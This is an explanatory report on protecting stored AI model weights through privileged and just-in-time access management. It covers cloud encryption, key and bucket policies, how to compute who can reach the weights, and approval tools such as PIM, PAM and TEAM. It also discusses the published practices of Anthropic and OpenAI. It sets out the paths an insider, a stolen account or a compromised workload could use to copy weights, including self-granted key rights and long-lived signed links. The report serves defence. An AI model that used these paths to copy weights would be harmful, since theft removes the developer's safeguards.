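# Privileged and just-in-time access management for stored AI model weights

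## Stored model weights and the privileges that reach them

Privileged access management is the part of computer security that governs who holds powerful accounts, for how long, and how their use is recorded. Just-in-time access management is a stricter form in which people have no privileged access by default and receive it for a limited time on request. AI developers apply both to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are files, usually stored encrypted in the cloud, and any account with enough privilege over the files and their encryption keys can copy the weights.

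Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. The research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts for a study of weight theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and hardware to run it, at a cost RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The developer's safeguards no longer apply. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), in which the AI developer Anthropic describes how it secured its model Claude Opus 4, points out that a thief can run stolen weights on outside hardware, where the company can't monitor them. A leaked file also can't be recalled, and RAND counted one leading model, arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

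### Checkpoints, and where the copies sit

A model in development exists in many copies, most of them checkpoints, which are snapshots that the training software saves so that work can resume from that point. Training on thousands of processors fails often. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) cites the 54-day training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which had a failure every 2.8 hours. Engineers also go back to an earlier checkpoint when training becomes unstable, and they start later rounds of training from saved checkpoints. Some of these uses require a checkpoint at every training step.

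A full checkpoint includes both the weights and the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight and needs in order to restart. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Maurya and colleagues measured 25 GB of weights and 148 GB of optimizer state. A thief who only wants to run the model needs only the weights, which in this case are about a seventh of the checkpoint. The thief also may not need a cluster that matches the original. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes the Allen Institute for AI's training software, which records each saved piece by its place in the whole model so that a run can resume on a different arrangement of machines.

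Even a small project puts copies of its weights in many places. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on software-engineering tasks at the company Snowflake, using one server for training and three for generating attempts. Every fifteen steps, the training server wrote a 923 GB checkpoint to its own local disk, because that was faster than the shared file system. It also exported about 225 GB of weights for serving and evaluation. After every step, about every 22 minutes, it sent about 260 GB of fresh weights to six inference engines, the programs that run the model. The original weights came from a public release, so secrecy hardly mattered. A developer with a secret model and the same layout would have to protect the training server's local disk, the exported files and the memory of the three other servers.

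RAND distinguishes five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations on a customer's premises. Its list of attack routes includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, like those described in the previous paragraph. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices. Most of what follows concerns the durable copies, which developers typically keep in storage buckets. A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service, with its own access rules. Those rules do not protect copies outside the bucket, so anyone who can administer a training server can access the checkpoint on its disk.

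### Envelope encryption

Cloud providers encrypt stored files and use a key management system (KMS) to hold encryption keys and control who may decrypt with them. Model weights are too large for the KMS to encrypt directly. Google's KMS, for instance, accepts at most 64 KiB of data per request, and a checkpoint can be ten million times larger. Providers therefore use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and a master key inside the KMS encrypts the data key.

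AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the sequence for its storage service, S3. When somebody uploads a file:

1. S3 requests a data key from the KMS.
2. The KMS generates one, encrypts a copy of it under the master key, and returns both the plain and the encrypted version.
3. S3 encrypts the file with the plain data key and then removes that key from memory as soon as it can.
4. S3 stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted file.

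To read a file, S3 sends the encrypted data key to the KMS, which decrypts it with the master key and returns it. S3 then uses the data key to decrypt the file. The master key never leaves the KMS, and Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* explains that the same is true of Google's equivalent service. Someone who steals the disks therefore can't read the weights. But S3 will decrypt them for any account with the right permissions, so encryption at rest makes the security of the weights depend on who holds those permissions.

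On AWS, a person needs two permissions to download model weights that the developer has chosen to encrypt with a KMS key. AWS's sample policy for such downloads allows `s3:GetObject`, which fetches the file from the bucket, and `kms:Decrypt`, which uses the key. Without `kms:Decrypt`, the download fails. By default, S3 encrypts files with keys that Amazon manages, so the developer has no separate key permission to withhold.

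The two-permission rule does not apply on Google Cloud or Azure, where permission to read the file is enough. On Google Cloud, a special account belonging to the storage service decrypts the file, and Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)* states that the reader needs no decryption role on the key. Microsoft describes a similar design for Azure, where the storage account's own identity unlocks the key. On both services, the developer can still block all reads at once by disabling the key. A developer who wants to require two separate permissions on those clouds can encrypt the weights before uploading them, with data keys that the KMS has wrapped. Each reader must then get the KMS to unwrap the data key, which requires writing and maintaining extra software.

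### Reading the weights and changing the rules

People who can edit the list of accounts allowed to read the bucket and use the key can also reach the weights, even if their own accounts are not on the list.

When someone creates a master key through the AWS web console, the default rules let the key's administrators give themselves permission to decrypt the weights it protects. AWS's *Default key policy* separates key users, who may encrypt and decrypt, from key administrators, who may manage the key but not decrypt anything with it. However, administrators also have the `kms:PutKeyPolicy` permission, which lets them replace the key's rules. AWS warns in the same document that they can use it to give themselves and others permissions that the policy had not listed.

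An administrator who manages both the key and the bucket, or someone who has stolen that administrator's account, could add the account to the key's users and the bucket's readers, download the checkpoint, and then restore both sets of rules. A list of readers drawn up the day before or the day after would not include the account. Only a log of the rule changes and the download would show what happened.

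Some permissions give less obvious control over who can decrypt. Under the first statement in the default key policy, the AWS account that owns the key can grant use of it through account-wide permission policies, so a person who can write those policies can grant the right to decrypt without changing the key's own policy. (An AWS account here is a whole customer environment with many users, not one person's login.) Where the rules depend on labels attached to a key, a person who can edit the labels may be able to decide who uses the key.

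A developer cannot remove all these powers, because somebody has to be able to change the rules, or at least to obtain that ability. AWS gives the example of a key policy that names a single user. If that user is deleted, nobody can manage the key until AWS Support steps in. A developer can, however, split the power between people. If one person administers the key and another the bucket, and neither can edit account-wide permissions, an attacker on AWS has to compromise two users' accounts instead of one. The split gives less protection on Google Cloud or Azure, where the storage service already has permission to decrypt, so an administrator who can grant access to the bucket needs no permissions on the key.

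Privileged access therefore has to include any ability to read weights, use their keys, or change the rules that protect the weights or keys.

### Standing access and on-request access

An engineer may need one checkpoint for two hours to find out why a model has started giving odd answers. An administrator can solve this quickly by adding the engineer's account to the group that can read the bucket and use the key. If the account stays in the group after the engineer finishes that afternoon, then after a year it has had 8,760 hours of access for two hours of work. This is standing access, a privilege that an account holds all the time, even when nobody is using it.

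Under on-request access, the engineer starts with no access to the weights but may request it, which makes the engineer an eligible person. In the request, the engineer names the checkpoint and gives a reason. If the rules require two-party approval, a second person must authorise the request. The system then adds the permissions and automatically removes them two hours later. Each approved, time-limited period of access is a grant, so the engineer needs a new grant to look at the checkpoint again the next morning.

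Because access is granted only for a limited time, an attacker who captures the account on a random day will probably be unable to reach anything with it. But the time limit does not protect weights the account has already copied. Copying a 225 GB set of weights, the size that Yao and He exported, takes a sustained 250 megabits per second for two hours, which is modest for a data centre. If the engineer's permissions allow downloading, a grant of ordinary length is long enough to take the whole model. An attacker can also request access from a stolen account that is eligible for it, and may succeed if the approver does not look closely.

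### What a strong login leaves open

RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights. Access management does not address several of them, such as training an imitation on the model's public answers or breaking into the data centre with weapons. It applies most directly to three threats: a stolen employee account, an insider, and a compromised program. The usual first defence against intruders is to require employees to log in with a physical security key as well as a password. This partly protects against stolen accounts but does not address the other two threats.

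A physical key will generally stop a thief who has tricked an employee out of a password. But Anthropic's list of attack routes also includes malware on employees' laptops and theft of the devices, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the machine it is plugged into. Once an employee has logged in properly, malware can act through the open session with every privilege the account holds at that moment, so the damage depends on what those privileges are.

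Login checks don't stop insiders, because insiders are authorized to log in. The routes RAND lists include bribery, extortion and getting a confederate hired. Its experts disagreed about many kinds of attack but broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Removing standing access reduces the number of employees who could copy the weights alone and unobserved, but not to zero. Anthropic's 2025 standard defined a "basic" insider as someone with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process weights, and a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has persistent access or can request time-limited access. It therefore grouped people eligible to request access with those who had standing access, and it was not meant to stop anyone in that group. Grouping them together seems right, because a developer that moves fifty engineers from standing access to eligibility makes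 theft harder for each of them, but all fifty remain potential insider threats.

Compromised programs are a different problem because no person logs in, so there is nobody to ask for a security key. A training job or an inference server runs under a workload identity, an account that belongs to the program, and it needs to read weights to work. An attacker who slips malicious code into a software library that the job loads, or who finds a prompt that makes the server execute commands, gains that identity and access to everything it may read.

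In all three cases, the system can identify the account correctly and still expose the weights, because identifying an account does not show whether its permissions are appropriate. An engineer who changed teams two years ago may still have the old team's permissions, or an evaluation script that needs one file may run under an account that can read every storage bucket.

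## Listing who can reach the weights and removing standing access

Removing permissions that an engineer still holds from an old team takes a minute, but finding them takes longer because cloud services spread the relevant permissions over several places. Before removing any access, a developer has to find every copy of the weights, list the permissions that apply to each copy, work out which accounts can obtain a readable file, and add everyone who could give themselves that ability. A developer who starts by removing readers from the main bucket may leave a second copy open to the whole company.

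### Finding every copy

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft describes five levels of security. At level 2, researchers may still copy weights to other servers, but the developer must either block copies that break its storage rules or regularly search the network for them. At level 3, the weights are stored in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't freely make more copies. RAND's guide to security controls also recommends a central inventory of production models. That inventory would omit checkpoints from an unfinished run and a researcher's experimental copy, so the list for access management has to include those too.

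File size is a good way to search for weights, since few other files in a company come near the 225 GB of weights that Yao and He exported. Training software often splits a checkpoint into many smaller files, so the search should total the size of each folder. The settings of past training jobs show where those jobs wrote checkpoints.

Some copies of the weights are made unintentionally. A bucket that keeps old versions of its files still holds the weights after somebody deletes them. A snapshot of a training server's disk contains any checkpoint stored there at the time, and anyone who can restore the snapshot to a new machine can read that checkpoint. The RAND guide recommends backing up weights regularly, and each backup is another set of files to protect, perhaps with different administrators.

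Forgotten copies usually come from routine work. For example, a researcher copies a checkpoint to a scratch bucket for a week's experiment and then moves to another project. The storage service decrypts the original and encrypts the copy under the scratch bucket's default key, so the restrictions on the original key don't apply to the copy. If the scratch bucket is on AWS and still has the default encryption, only the bucket's read permissions protect the copy. The inventory should record each copy's model, location, encryption key, owner and deletion date. Deleting an unneeded copy is better than correcting its permissions, because deletion ends everyone's access at once.

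### Listing permissions layer by layer

For each remaining copy in a bucket, the developer lists the people and programs that appear in five layers:

1. **The bucket policy**, which names accounts that may read the files or change the bucket's rules.
2. **Identity policies**, which give permissions to a person, a group or a role. A role is a set of permissions that people or programs can take on.
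3. **The key policy and key grants**, which control decryption. Key grants are an AWS feature for delegating use of a key. They have nothing to do with the time-limited grants of on-request access.
4. **Organisation administrators**, who can enter or reconfigure the cloud environment that contains the bucket.
5. **Machine administrators**, who control the servers that load the weights.

The bucket policy alone is not enough to determine who can read the bucket. Within one AWS account, either the bucket policy or an identity policy can grant read access to a file, unless another rule denies it. On Google Cloud, a role granted on a project, a folder or the whole organisation also applies to every bucket under it.

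Suppose an engineer wrote a wildcard role for a data pipeline three years ago, using an asterisk to let it read all buckets. The role could read the weights bucket from the day that bucket was created, but a search of the policies for the bucket's name would not find the role. Asterisks can also stand for actions. AWS uses them in the default permissions of key administrators, who automatically gain any new operation whose name fits the pattern. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Separation of duties* warned against broad roles such as Owner, which allows both administering and using keys.

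Key policies are easy to misread. On AWS, nobody has any permission on a key by default, not even the person who created it, so every permission must come from the key policy, an identity policy or a key grant. But when a developer creates a key through AWS's programming interface without supplying a policy, AWS writes one that contains only the account-wide statement, which lets anyone who can write identity policies give out permission to decrypt. AWS's *Examining the key policy* explains that this single entry stands for the entire AWS account rather than one user, and that users and roles may have access without appearing in the policy.

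If the developer deletes the statement, identity policies can no longer allow use of the key, although they can still deny it. The key policy must then name its administrators, and if all of them leave, the developer is locked out. As a compromise, the developer can keep the statement but limit it to administrative operations. An account administrator could still edit the key policy to restore decryption, but that extra change gives the security team another chance to notice.

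Organisation administrators often have access that the weights team never set up. AWS's *Authorization and Authentication* notes that each AWS account created through an organisation gets a default role that trusts the organisation's management account and has full administrator permissions. A person who controls the management account can use this role to enter the account that holds the weights.

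Machine administrators might not be listed in the bucket policy or the key policy, but anyone with full control of an inference server can read the decrypted weights from its memory or disk, or use the server's workload identity to download them again.

### Links that work without an account

A shared link can bypass all five lists. In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published image-recognition models on the code-hosting site GitHub, with a link for downloading them from Azure. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed piece of text that gives anyone who has it the access its creator chose. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the link, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the token gave full control of an entire storage account. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees'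 computers that contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

The token was due to expire in October 2021, but somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz reported it in June 2023, Microsoft cancelled it two days later, and the two companies disclosed the exposure that September. Microsoft (2023) found no exposure of customer data. The models were meant to be public, but the token would also have given access to any secret weights in the same storage account. It also gave write access, so an attacker could have replaced the models with files that ran malicious code on the computers of anyone who downloaded them.

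The storage account would have looked private to an administrator who inspected it. The creator's browser makes this type of token by signing it with the account's key, and Azure keeps no record of its creation. Microsoft's scanner had detected the link on GitHub, but the company wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive.

An inventory on Azure therefore has to count anyone who can obtain a storage account's key as a reader of everything in the account. That person may also have already made links that nobody else knows about. To cancel those links, the developer has to replace the key, which also breaks every legitimate link signed with it. Wiz suggests blocking access to the keys first and then replacing them. People can still create links tied to their own identity, which last at most seven days. Microsoft advises limiting a link to the files its user needs and to an hour or less.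 The problem extended beyond one research group. Trend Micro, another security company, has since described a further Microsoft link whose token allowed outsiders to read, write and delete files.

### Computing effective access

The developer now has to combine the lists into one list of accounts that can obtain readable weights. On AWS, if the file is encrypted with a KMS key that the developer manages, these are the accounts that can both read the file and decrypt with that key.

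Let *R′* be *R* plus everyone who could make themselves a reader, and *K′* be *K* plus everyone who could make themselves a key user. The accounts that could reach the weights without help are those in *R′* ∩ *K′*, together with the administrators of machines that load the weights. For example, a key administrator who can read the bucket but can't currently decrypt is not in *R* ∩ *K*, but could join it with one policy change. On Google Cloud, the storage service decrypts for any permitted reader, so *R′* replaces *R′* ∩ *K′*.

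The difference between the two clouds changes the answer for some ordinary jobs:

| Account | Can it reach the weights alone on AWS? | On Google Cloud? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who can read the file and use the key | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst who can read every bucket but use no keys | No | Yes |
| Storage administrator who can change only the bucket's rules | No | Yes, by adding a reader |
| Key administrator with no storage permissions | No | No |
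| Administrator who can change anyone's permissions | Yes, if the key has the account-wide statement | Yes |
| Administrator of a server that has loaded the weights | Yes | Yes |

The list must also include people who could take over an account already on it, by resetting its login, joining its group or changing who may take on its role. Helpdesk workers who can reset an administrator's security key are easy to miss. Each addition can lead to others, so the developer repeats this step until no new names appear.

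Software can do part of the calculation. In 2025, AWS added a tool to its IAM Access Analyzer that works out daily which users and roles in an organisation can reach chosen buckets. It combines bucket policies, identity policies and organisation-wide limits, so it would catch the wildcard role. However, the supported resources listed in AWS's *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria* don't include KMS keys, server disk snapshots or shared file systems. The developer has to list the key's users separately and compare the two lists. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* also says the tool can't produce these findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles, which a large company can reach partly through the roles its automated systems use.

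Google Cloud has a monitoring check that flags any account that can both administer and use the same key. Passing the check is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because it covers only permissions on the key.

### Separating storage administrators from key administrators

Splitting these jobs keeps a storage administrator out of *K′* and a key administrator out of *R′*. Google Cloud's *Separation of duties* describes a strict version, in which a central security team runs a keys-only project and has no access to the projects that contain the files. Google recommends it for organisations whose regulations require that isolation, and rates it as highly complex to set up. Keeping keys and files in one project is simpler, but the developer then has to control the roles granted inside it. Weights occupy few projects compared with the rest of a company's data, so a developer can manage the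 extra setup for them even if it uses the simpler version elsewhere.

On AWS, the equivalent is to put the key in a different AWS account from the bucket. But if the key policy allows a role in the bucket's account to decrypt, an administrator of that account can change who can assume the role, and so gain the ability to decrypt without changing the key policy. The separation works only if something also stops that administrator from editing the role.

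On Google Cloud, the main benefit of the split is that a separate team can disable the key even if an attacker controls the bucket.

### Deny rules that bind administrators

An administrator can usually add a missing permission. A deny rule set higher in the organisation overrides the added permission, so it can restrict people with full control lower down.

Service control policies are AWS's organisation-wide limits on users and roles. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, they apply to every user and role in a member account, including the root user, the login with full access that comes with the account. A developer could use one to stop everyone except a short list of roles from reading the weights bucket, and to stop local administrators from editing those roles.

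These policies don't restrict the management account, so a developer should keep weights out of it and let very few people log in to it. They also don't restrict the roles that AWS reserves for its linked services, or outside users whom a bucket policy lets in. AWS (2024) introduced resource control policies, which can restrict outside users because they apply to the bucket or key itself. An AWS sample policy denies every key operation to people outside the organisation, even if the key policy allows it. Resource control policies don't cover keys that AWS manages for customers, which is another reason to encrypt weights with a key the developer controls.

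Google Cloud checks deny rules before the permissions in a person's roles. Google's *Deny policies* explains that a developer can attach a rule to a project, a folder or the whole organisation, and that a more permissive rule at a lower level can't override it. Google recommends using these rules to stop people from decrypting data directly, so that only service accounts use the key. Such a rule doesn't affect ordinary downloads, so the developer needs a second rule that denies permission to read the files. Rules can deny only some permissions, so it's worth checking Google's list before relying on one.

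Deny rules usually have exceptions. If a rule exempts members of a group called `weights-admins`, anyone who can add members to that group can get around the rule. The list of people who can reach the weights should include them, along with anyone who can edit or detach the rule. A deny rule therefore moves control from many local administrators to a few central ones, whom the developer can watch more closely.

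A mistaken deny rule can also stop a training run. AWS advises testing a service control policy on one or a few accounts before applying it to the whole organisation.

### Sizing roles to one model

An engineer who debugs one model shouldn't receive a role that can read every model. On AWS, a role can be limited to a single path in a bucket, such as the folder with one model's checkpoints. If each model also has its own encryption key, a role mistakenly given read access to the whole bucket still can't decrypt the other models. On Google Cloud, separate keys let the developer block reads of one model without interrupting the rest. Google's deny rules attach to projects, not individual buckets, so they are easier to write when each important model has its own project.

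If roles are so narrow that a routine task touching forty checkpoints needs forty separate requests, engineers will press for broader roles and administrators will probably give in. One role per model, with a separate role for the final weights, is a reasonable starting point.

### Removing what nobody uses

Permissions that nobody uses should be removed first, and there are likely to be many. The newest measurement based on actual use comes from Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*, an undated article that cites figures from 2025. In the company clouds Sonrai analysed, 92% of identities with sensitive permissions had not used them in 90 days, and 87% of those idle identities belonged to programs or machines. The 92% is a share of identities, not of permissions as the title suggests. The exact percentage deserves caution because Sonrai sells software that removes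 unused permissions and the article doesn't give the number of companies.

Other reports also found excess permissions, though they measured different things. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, from 2023, found that identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap*, which draws on the security company's 2026 data, found that 52% of non-human identities had critical excessive permissions. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that at 18% of organisations, AWS's AI services could take on roles with serious excess permissions. None of these figures measures access to model weights at AI developers, which may guard their weights more carefully than ordinary companies guard their data.

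AWS's analyser can list roles and permissions that have not been used for a chosen number of days. Ninety days is a sensible first filter, but it will also flag a role that is used only once a year to restore backups. For doubtful cases, Sonrai recommends keeping the identity and blocking its permissions, so that somebody can restore them quickly. Sonrai reports that companies using its product then received an average of six requests for access per 90 days. If that is typical, removing unused access interrupts very little work.

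People who use their standing access need a replacement before it is removed. Those who only run the model can use an interface that returns its answers without exposing the files, and RAND judged that most uses of weights don't need free read access. Many existing tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals need the full weights, so their users become eligible to request access when they need it.

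Removing an account from a reader list may not end all access. On AWS, a key grant can still allow decryption even after the account has been removed from the key policy, and on Azure, a signed link can keep working after its creator loses permissions. The developer should revoke these grants and links, then use one of the removed accounts to try to download a harmless test file from the same location.

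### Deciding which privileges stay

Some standing access has to remain. An inference server that restarts overnight must load the weights without waiting for someone to approve it, and a training job must write checkpoints. On Google Cloud, the storage service needs permanent permission to use the encryption key. Emergency accounts must work when the access request system is down.

The request system is easy to overlook, but it needs permanent power to change the access rules so that it can add and remove other people's permissions. An attacker who controls it can therefore give any account access. Its administrators belong in *R′*, and on AWS also in *K′* if the system manages the key.

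For each standing privilege it keeps, the developer should write down who owns it, what would break without it, and when somebody will next check it. Having always had a privilege is not a reason for a team to keep it. An administrator who changes bucket rules twice a year can request that power each time instead of holding it permanently.

### Counting account-hours

A developer can measure the reduction in access in account-hours, the number of accounts that can read the weights multiplied by the hours each can read them. Suppose 200 people have permanent read access. Over a 168-hour week, their exposure is 200 × 168 = 33,600 account-hours. The developer then removes all permanent access and makes 20 people eligible for temporary access. If they need five two-hour grants a week between them, exposure falls to 5 × 2 = 10 account-hours, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

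An attacker who steals one of the 20 eligible accounts at a random moment has about a 0.3% chance of finding a grant active, since grants cover only 10 of the 20 × 168 = 3,360 account-hours in a week. But the attacker can still request a grant from the stolen account or wait for the engineer to receive one. With five grants a week among 20 people, each person receives one about every four weeks, so malware that stays hidden on an engineer's laptop for a month will probably be there when the engineer legitimately opens the weights.

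The 10 account-hours also exclude everyone who could change the access rules. If four administrators can make themselves readers and key users at any time, they add 4 × 168 = 672 account-hours of potential access a week, 67 times as much as the grants. Two workload identities that read the weights around the clock add another 336. Reporting only the 10 would omit most of the remaining exposure, so a developer should include the totals for administrators and workload identities beside that figure.

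The number of eligible people matters separately from account-hours. RAND's level 3 would allow at most 20 people to copy the weights and 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network. Its experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or impractical. Account-hours can't be used to settle this disagreement, because the total is 10 whether 20 or 200 eligible people share the same five grants a week.

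## Granting access on request

Suppose one of those 20 eligible engineers has to find out why a new model repeats itself in long conversations. Running the model through the ordinary interface hasn't explained the problem, so the engineer needs to open one checkpoint for an afternoon. The engineer must log in again, the request is checked against the developer's rules, and a second person decides whether to grant it. Afterwards, somebody checks how the engineer used the access.

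The three large cloud companies all provide software for granting access on request. Microsoft's Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM) grants temporary roles on Azure, and Google Cloud has Privileged Access Manager (PAM). AWS publishes sample code called Temporary Elevated Access Management (TEAM), which customers install and run themselves. In all three, an administrator decides in advance who may ask for which permissions, and for how long.

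### Writing the request

An access request needs to state the checkpoint, the length of time, and a specific reason. A reason such as "The model starts looping after about 50,000 tokens, and I need to record its internal activity at that point" gives the approver something to ask about, while "debugging" is too vague to question. A specific reason also lets a reviewer compare the files the engineer read with the files the task needed.

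The tools don't check whether a reason is true. In Microsoft's sample code for PIM, the requester's reason is "test" and the approver's is "Trusted User". Those are placeholders, but real employees could enter the same text. PIM can also require a support ticket number, but it doesn't check the number against any ticketing system, according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*.

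The engineer should also ask for as few files as the task allows. A checkpoint is rarely a single file, so the smallest practical grant is usually one folder. Access to a whole bucket makes sense for someone moving or restoring it. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* says requesters on its higher security tiers can limit a grant to one bucket, or to resources whose names begin with a given prefix. In TEAM, a request covers a predefined set of permissions in an entire AWS account, so an administrator who wants to limit access to one model has to write that limit into the set beforehand.

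### Confirming who is asking

The engineer should touch a physical security key when making the request, even after logging in with it that morning. Otherwise malware on the laptop could use the open session to request access.

In Privileged Identity Management (PIM), the basic setting that requires a second login factor to activate a role doesn't guarantee a fresh login for each request, because PIM may skip the prompt for somebody who already supplied a second factor earlier in the session. To get a fresh login each time, the administrator has to set up a separate login policy with its frequency set to "every time". Even then, a person who has just activated one role can activate others for ten minutes without another prompt.

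Microsoft warns that a person can activate a role on a company laptop and then use it from a different, unmanaged device. To prevent this, the developer can require a managed device for eligible people at all times, not only when they activate a role. Anyone who can edit these login policies can also weaken them, so the developer should guard those accounts as carefully as the approvers' accounts.

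### Choosing the approver

The software checks each request against the rules before a person sees it. According to AWS's *TEAM Policies*, a rule in TEAM specifies the people it covers, the AWS accounts and permissions they may request, the maximum duration, and whether they need approval. If a rule requires approval but no approver is assigned to that account, TEAM blocks the request. However, an administrator can switch off approval for the whole system, which also removes this protection.

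Several kinds of people could reasonably approve a request. A colleague on the same team understands the task and can answer quickly, but may share the requester's deadline. A manager knows whether anybody assigned the work. A security engineer is more independent but may not be able to judge whether a researcher needs the raw weights. For an ordinary checkpoint, the best approver is probably somebody from another team who knows the model. For the final weights of an unreleased model, it's worth adding a security engineer as a second approver.

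Approvers don't need access to the weights. PIM lets a developer choose approvers who hold no roles, so the developer can add approvers without letting more people read the weights.

Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* suggests that programs or AI agents could approve requests after validating the ticket. Such a program is useful for rejecting incomplete requests before they reach a person. But if it were the only approver, the requester would be the only person involved, and an attacker who had stolen the requester's account could open a ticket as well as make the request. Anyone who can edit the program could also approve any request.

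### Opening the session

Once the approver agrees, the tool changes the permissions. PAM adds the engineer's role to the access policy with a condition that makes it expire after a set time. TEAM links the engineer to the approved permissions, and the engineer then starts a session with temporary credentials, which are secret strings the cloud service uses to identify the session.

An access grant should last about as long as the task. Very short grants produce more requests and interruptions, while long ones leave access open after the work is done. Two hours is a reasonable default for looking at a checkpoint, with a working day as the maximum.

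The developer must also decide whether the engineer may download the weights or only work on them inside a controlled environment. With a download, the engineer can use familiar tools on any machine, but the copy stays on that machine after the grant ends. In a controlled environment, the engineer connects to a server on the developer's own network, loads the checkpoint there and sees only the results, but someone has to maintain that server and install the tools researchers want.

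Cloud storage does not distinguish between viewing a file and downloading it, so a controlled environment needs a separate control to keep files inside it. On AWS, for example, the bucket's rules can block any read from outside the environment's network. Without such a rule, an engineer with permission to read the checkpoint inside the environment could use that permission to download it to another machine.

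The length of an access grant matters because model weights can be copied quickly. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes about 27 minutes, so a thief with an approved one-hour grant could copy the whole model twice.

A shorter grant would barely help. PAM's shortest grant is 30 minutes, and an administrator can't set the maximum in PIM or TEAM below an hour, so each of these limits still leaves enough time to copy the weights. Slowing the connection out of the environment helps much more, because the same copy takes 44 hours at 100 megabits a second. A developer therefore has to limit outbound data as well to stop a thief whose access request was approved.

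### Ending the session and checking it

Access should end when the engineer finishes, even if the approved time hasn't run out. PAM lets requesters close their own grants, and AWS's TEAM lets either the requester or an approver do so. Microsoft's *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* notes that an administrator who disagrees with an approval can remove the active role. Approvers or security staff need to be able to cut off access without the engineer's help, because someone using the access to steal weights won't give it up voluntarily.

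The next day, somebody other than the engineer should compare the request with what the engineer read. The default settings may make that impossible. *Security and resiliency considerations*, in AWS's TEAM documentation, says that the TEAM log records management events but no data events unless the customer changes the default. The reviewer would see changes to settings, but not which checkpoint the engineer downloaded. Google's PAM deletes its own record of a grant 30 days after the grant ends, so a later reviewer has to use Google's audit logs.

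### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic discussed two-party control in a July 2023 post and described how it worked in May 2025. An employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second party. The second party must give that authorisation at the time of the request, so a manager's general approval from several months earlier wouldn't count. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

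Anthropic gives two reasons for the system. The second person's review makes it less likely that an attacker with one stolen account can reach the weights. The system also makes suspicious access easier to detect, because the security team has less to monitor. If nobody has standing access, a read without a grant is immediately suspicious, whereas if 200 people have permanent access, the same read might look like ordinary work.

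Two-party control was one of Anthropic's more than 100 security controls, alongside preliminary limits on outbound data. The company said it still had to resolve and reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls, but didn't say how many there were or whether any affected two-party control. This matters because one old script with permanent read access would let an attacker avoid the second person. Anthropic also didn't say how long a grant lasts, who may be the second party or whether employees can download the weights, so an outsider can't judge the system's strength from the description alone.

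### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes AccessManager, a service the company built to control researchers' and developers' access. OpenAI's research systems ran on Azure and used Microsoft's Entra ID to identify people, while AccessManager handled decisions about who could use what.

Each resource had a policy that named its approvers and could be strict or flexible. For storage holding model weights, the policy required multi-party approval, and grants expired after a set period unless somebody renewed them. OpenAI didn't publish the number of approvers, the length of a grant or whether a renewal needed new approval.

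AccessManager was unusual in using GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to help employees choose roles. Employees often don't know which of hundreds of roles they need, so they ask for a broad one that is sure to work. With AccessManager, they could search for a resource, and the model would suggest specific roles that gave access to it. The employee checked the suggestion when making the request, and approvers could catch a mistake if the policy required their approval.

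GPT-4 helped employees request narrower access, while human approvers still decided whether to grant access to the weights. The main danger was that it would suggest too broad a role. Employees quickly report a role that is too narrow because it blocks their work, but they can work normally with one that is too broad, and an approver may accept it because the software suggested it.

OpenAI had an outside consultancy and its own red team, a group that imitates attackers, attack its research environment. It also said that exceptions were sometimes vital for research, provided other safeguards compensated for them. Both companies combined a second approver with automatic expiry, and both acknowledged exceptions.

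### What the cloud tools can enforce

A developer that doesn't build its own system has to work within the limits of a cloud tool. These are the documented limits for PIM with Azure resources, PAM and TEAM:

| | Microsoft PIM | Google Cloud PAM | AWS TEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest maximum duration an administrator can set | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Highest maximum duration | 24 hours | 7 days | 8,000 hours |
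| Is approval required? | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Approvals per request | One | Up to five at each of two levels | One |

All three can provide a two-hour grant with one approver. They differ more in how long a careless administrator could let access last. TEAM's upper limit is about 11 months, which is effectively standing access. PIM has the shortest limit on activations, but it also lets administrators assign roles permanently unless they turn that option off.

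PIM can't require two approvals. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers, but the first to respond decides the request, so a second approver only helps when the other is away. Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* describes two-level approval, in which every required approver must agree and any one can refuse. Google still labels this a preview feature and restricts it to customers on its higher security tiers.

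PIM rules for a role on an Azure subscription don't carry down to the same role on a resource group inside it. A developer could therefore require approval for the role on the subscription but leave it available without approval on the resource group that holds the weights.

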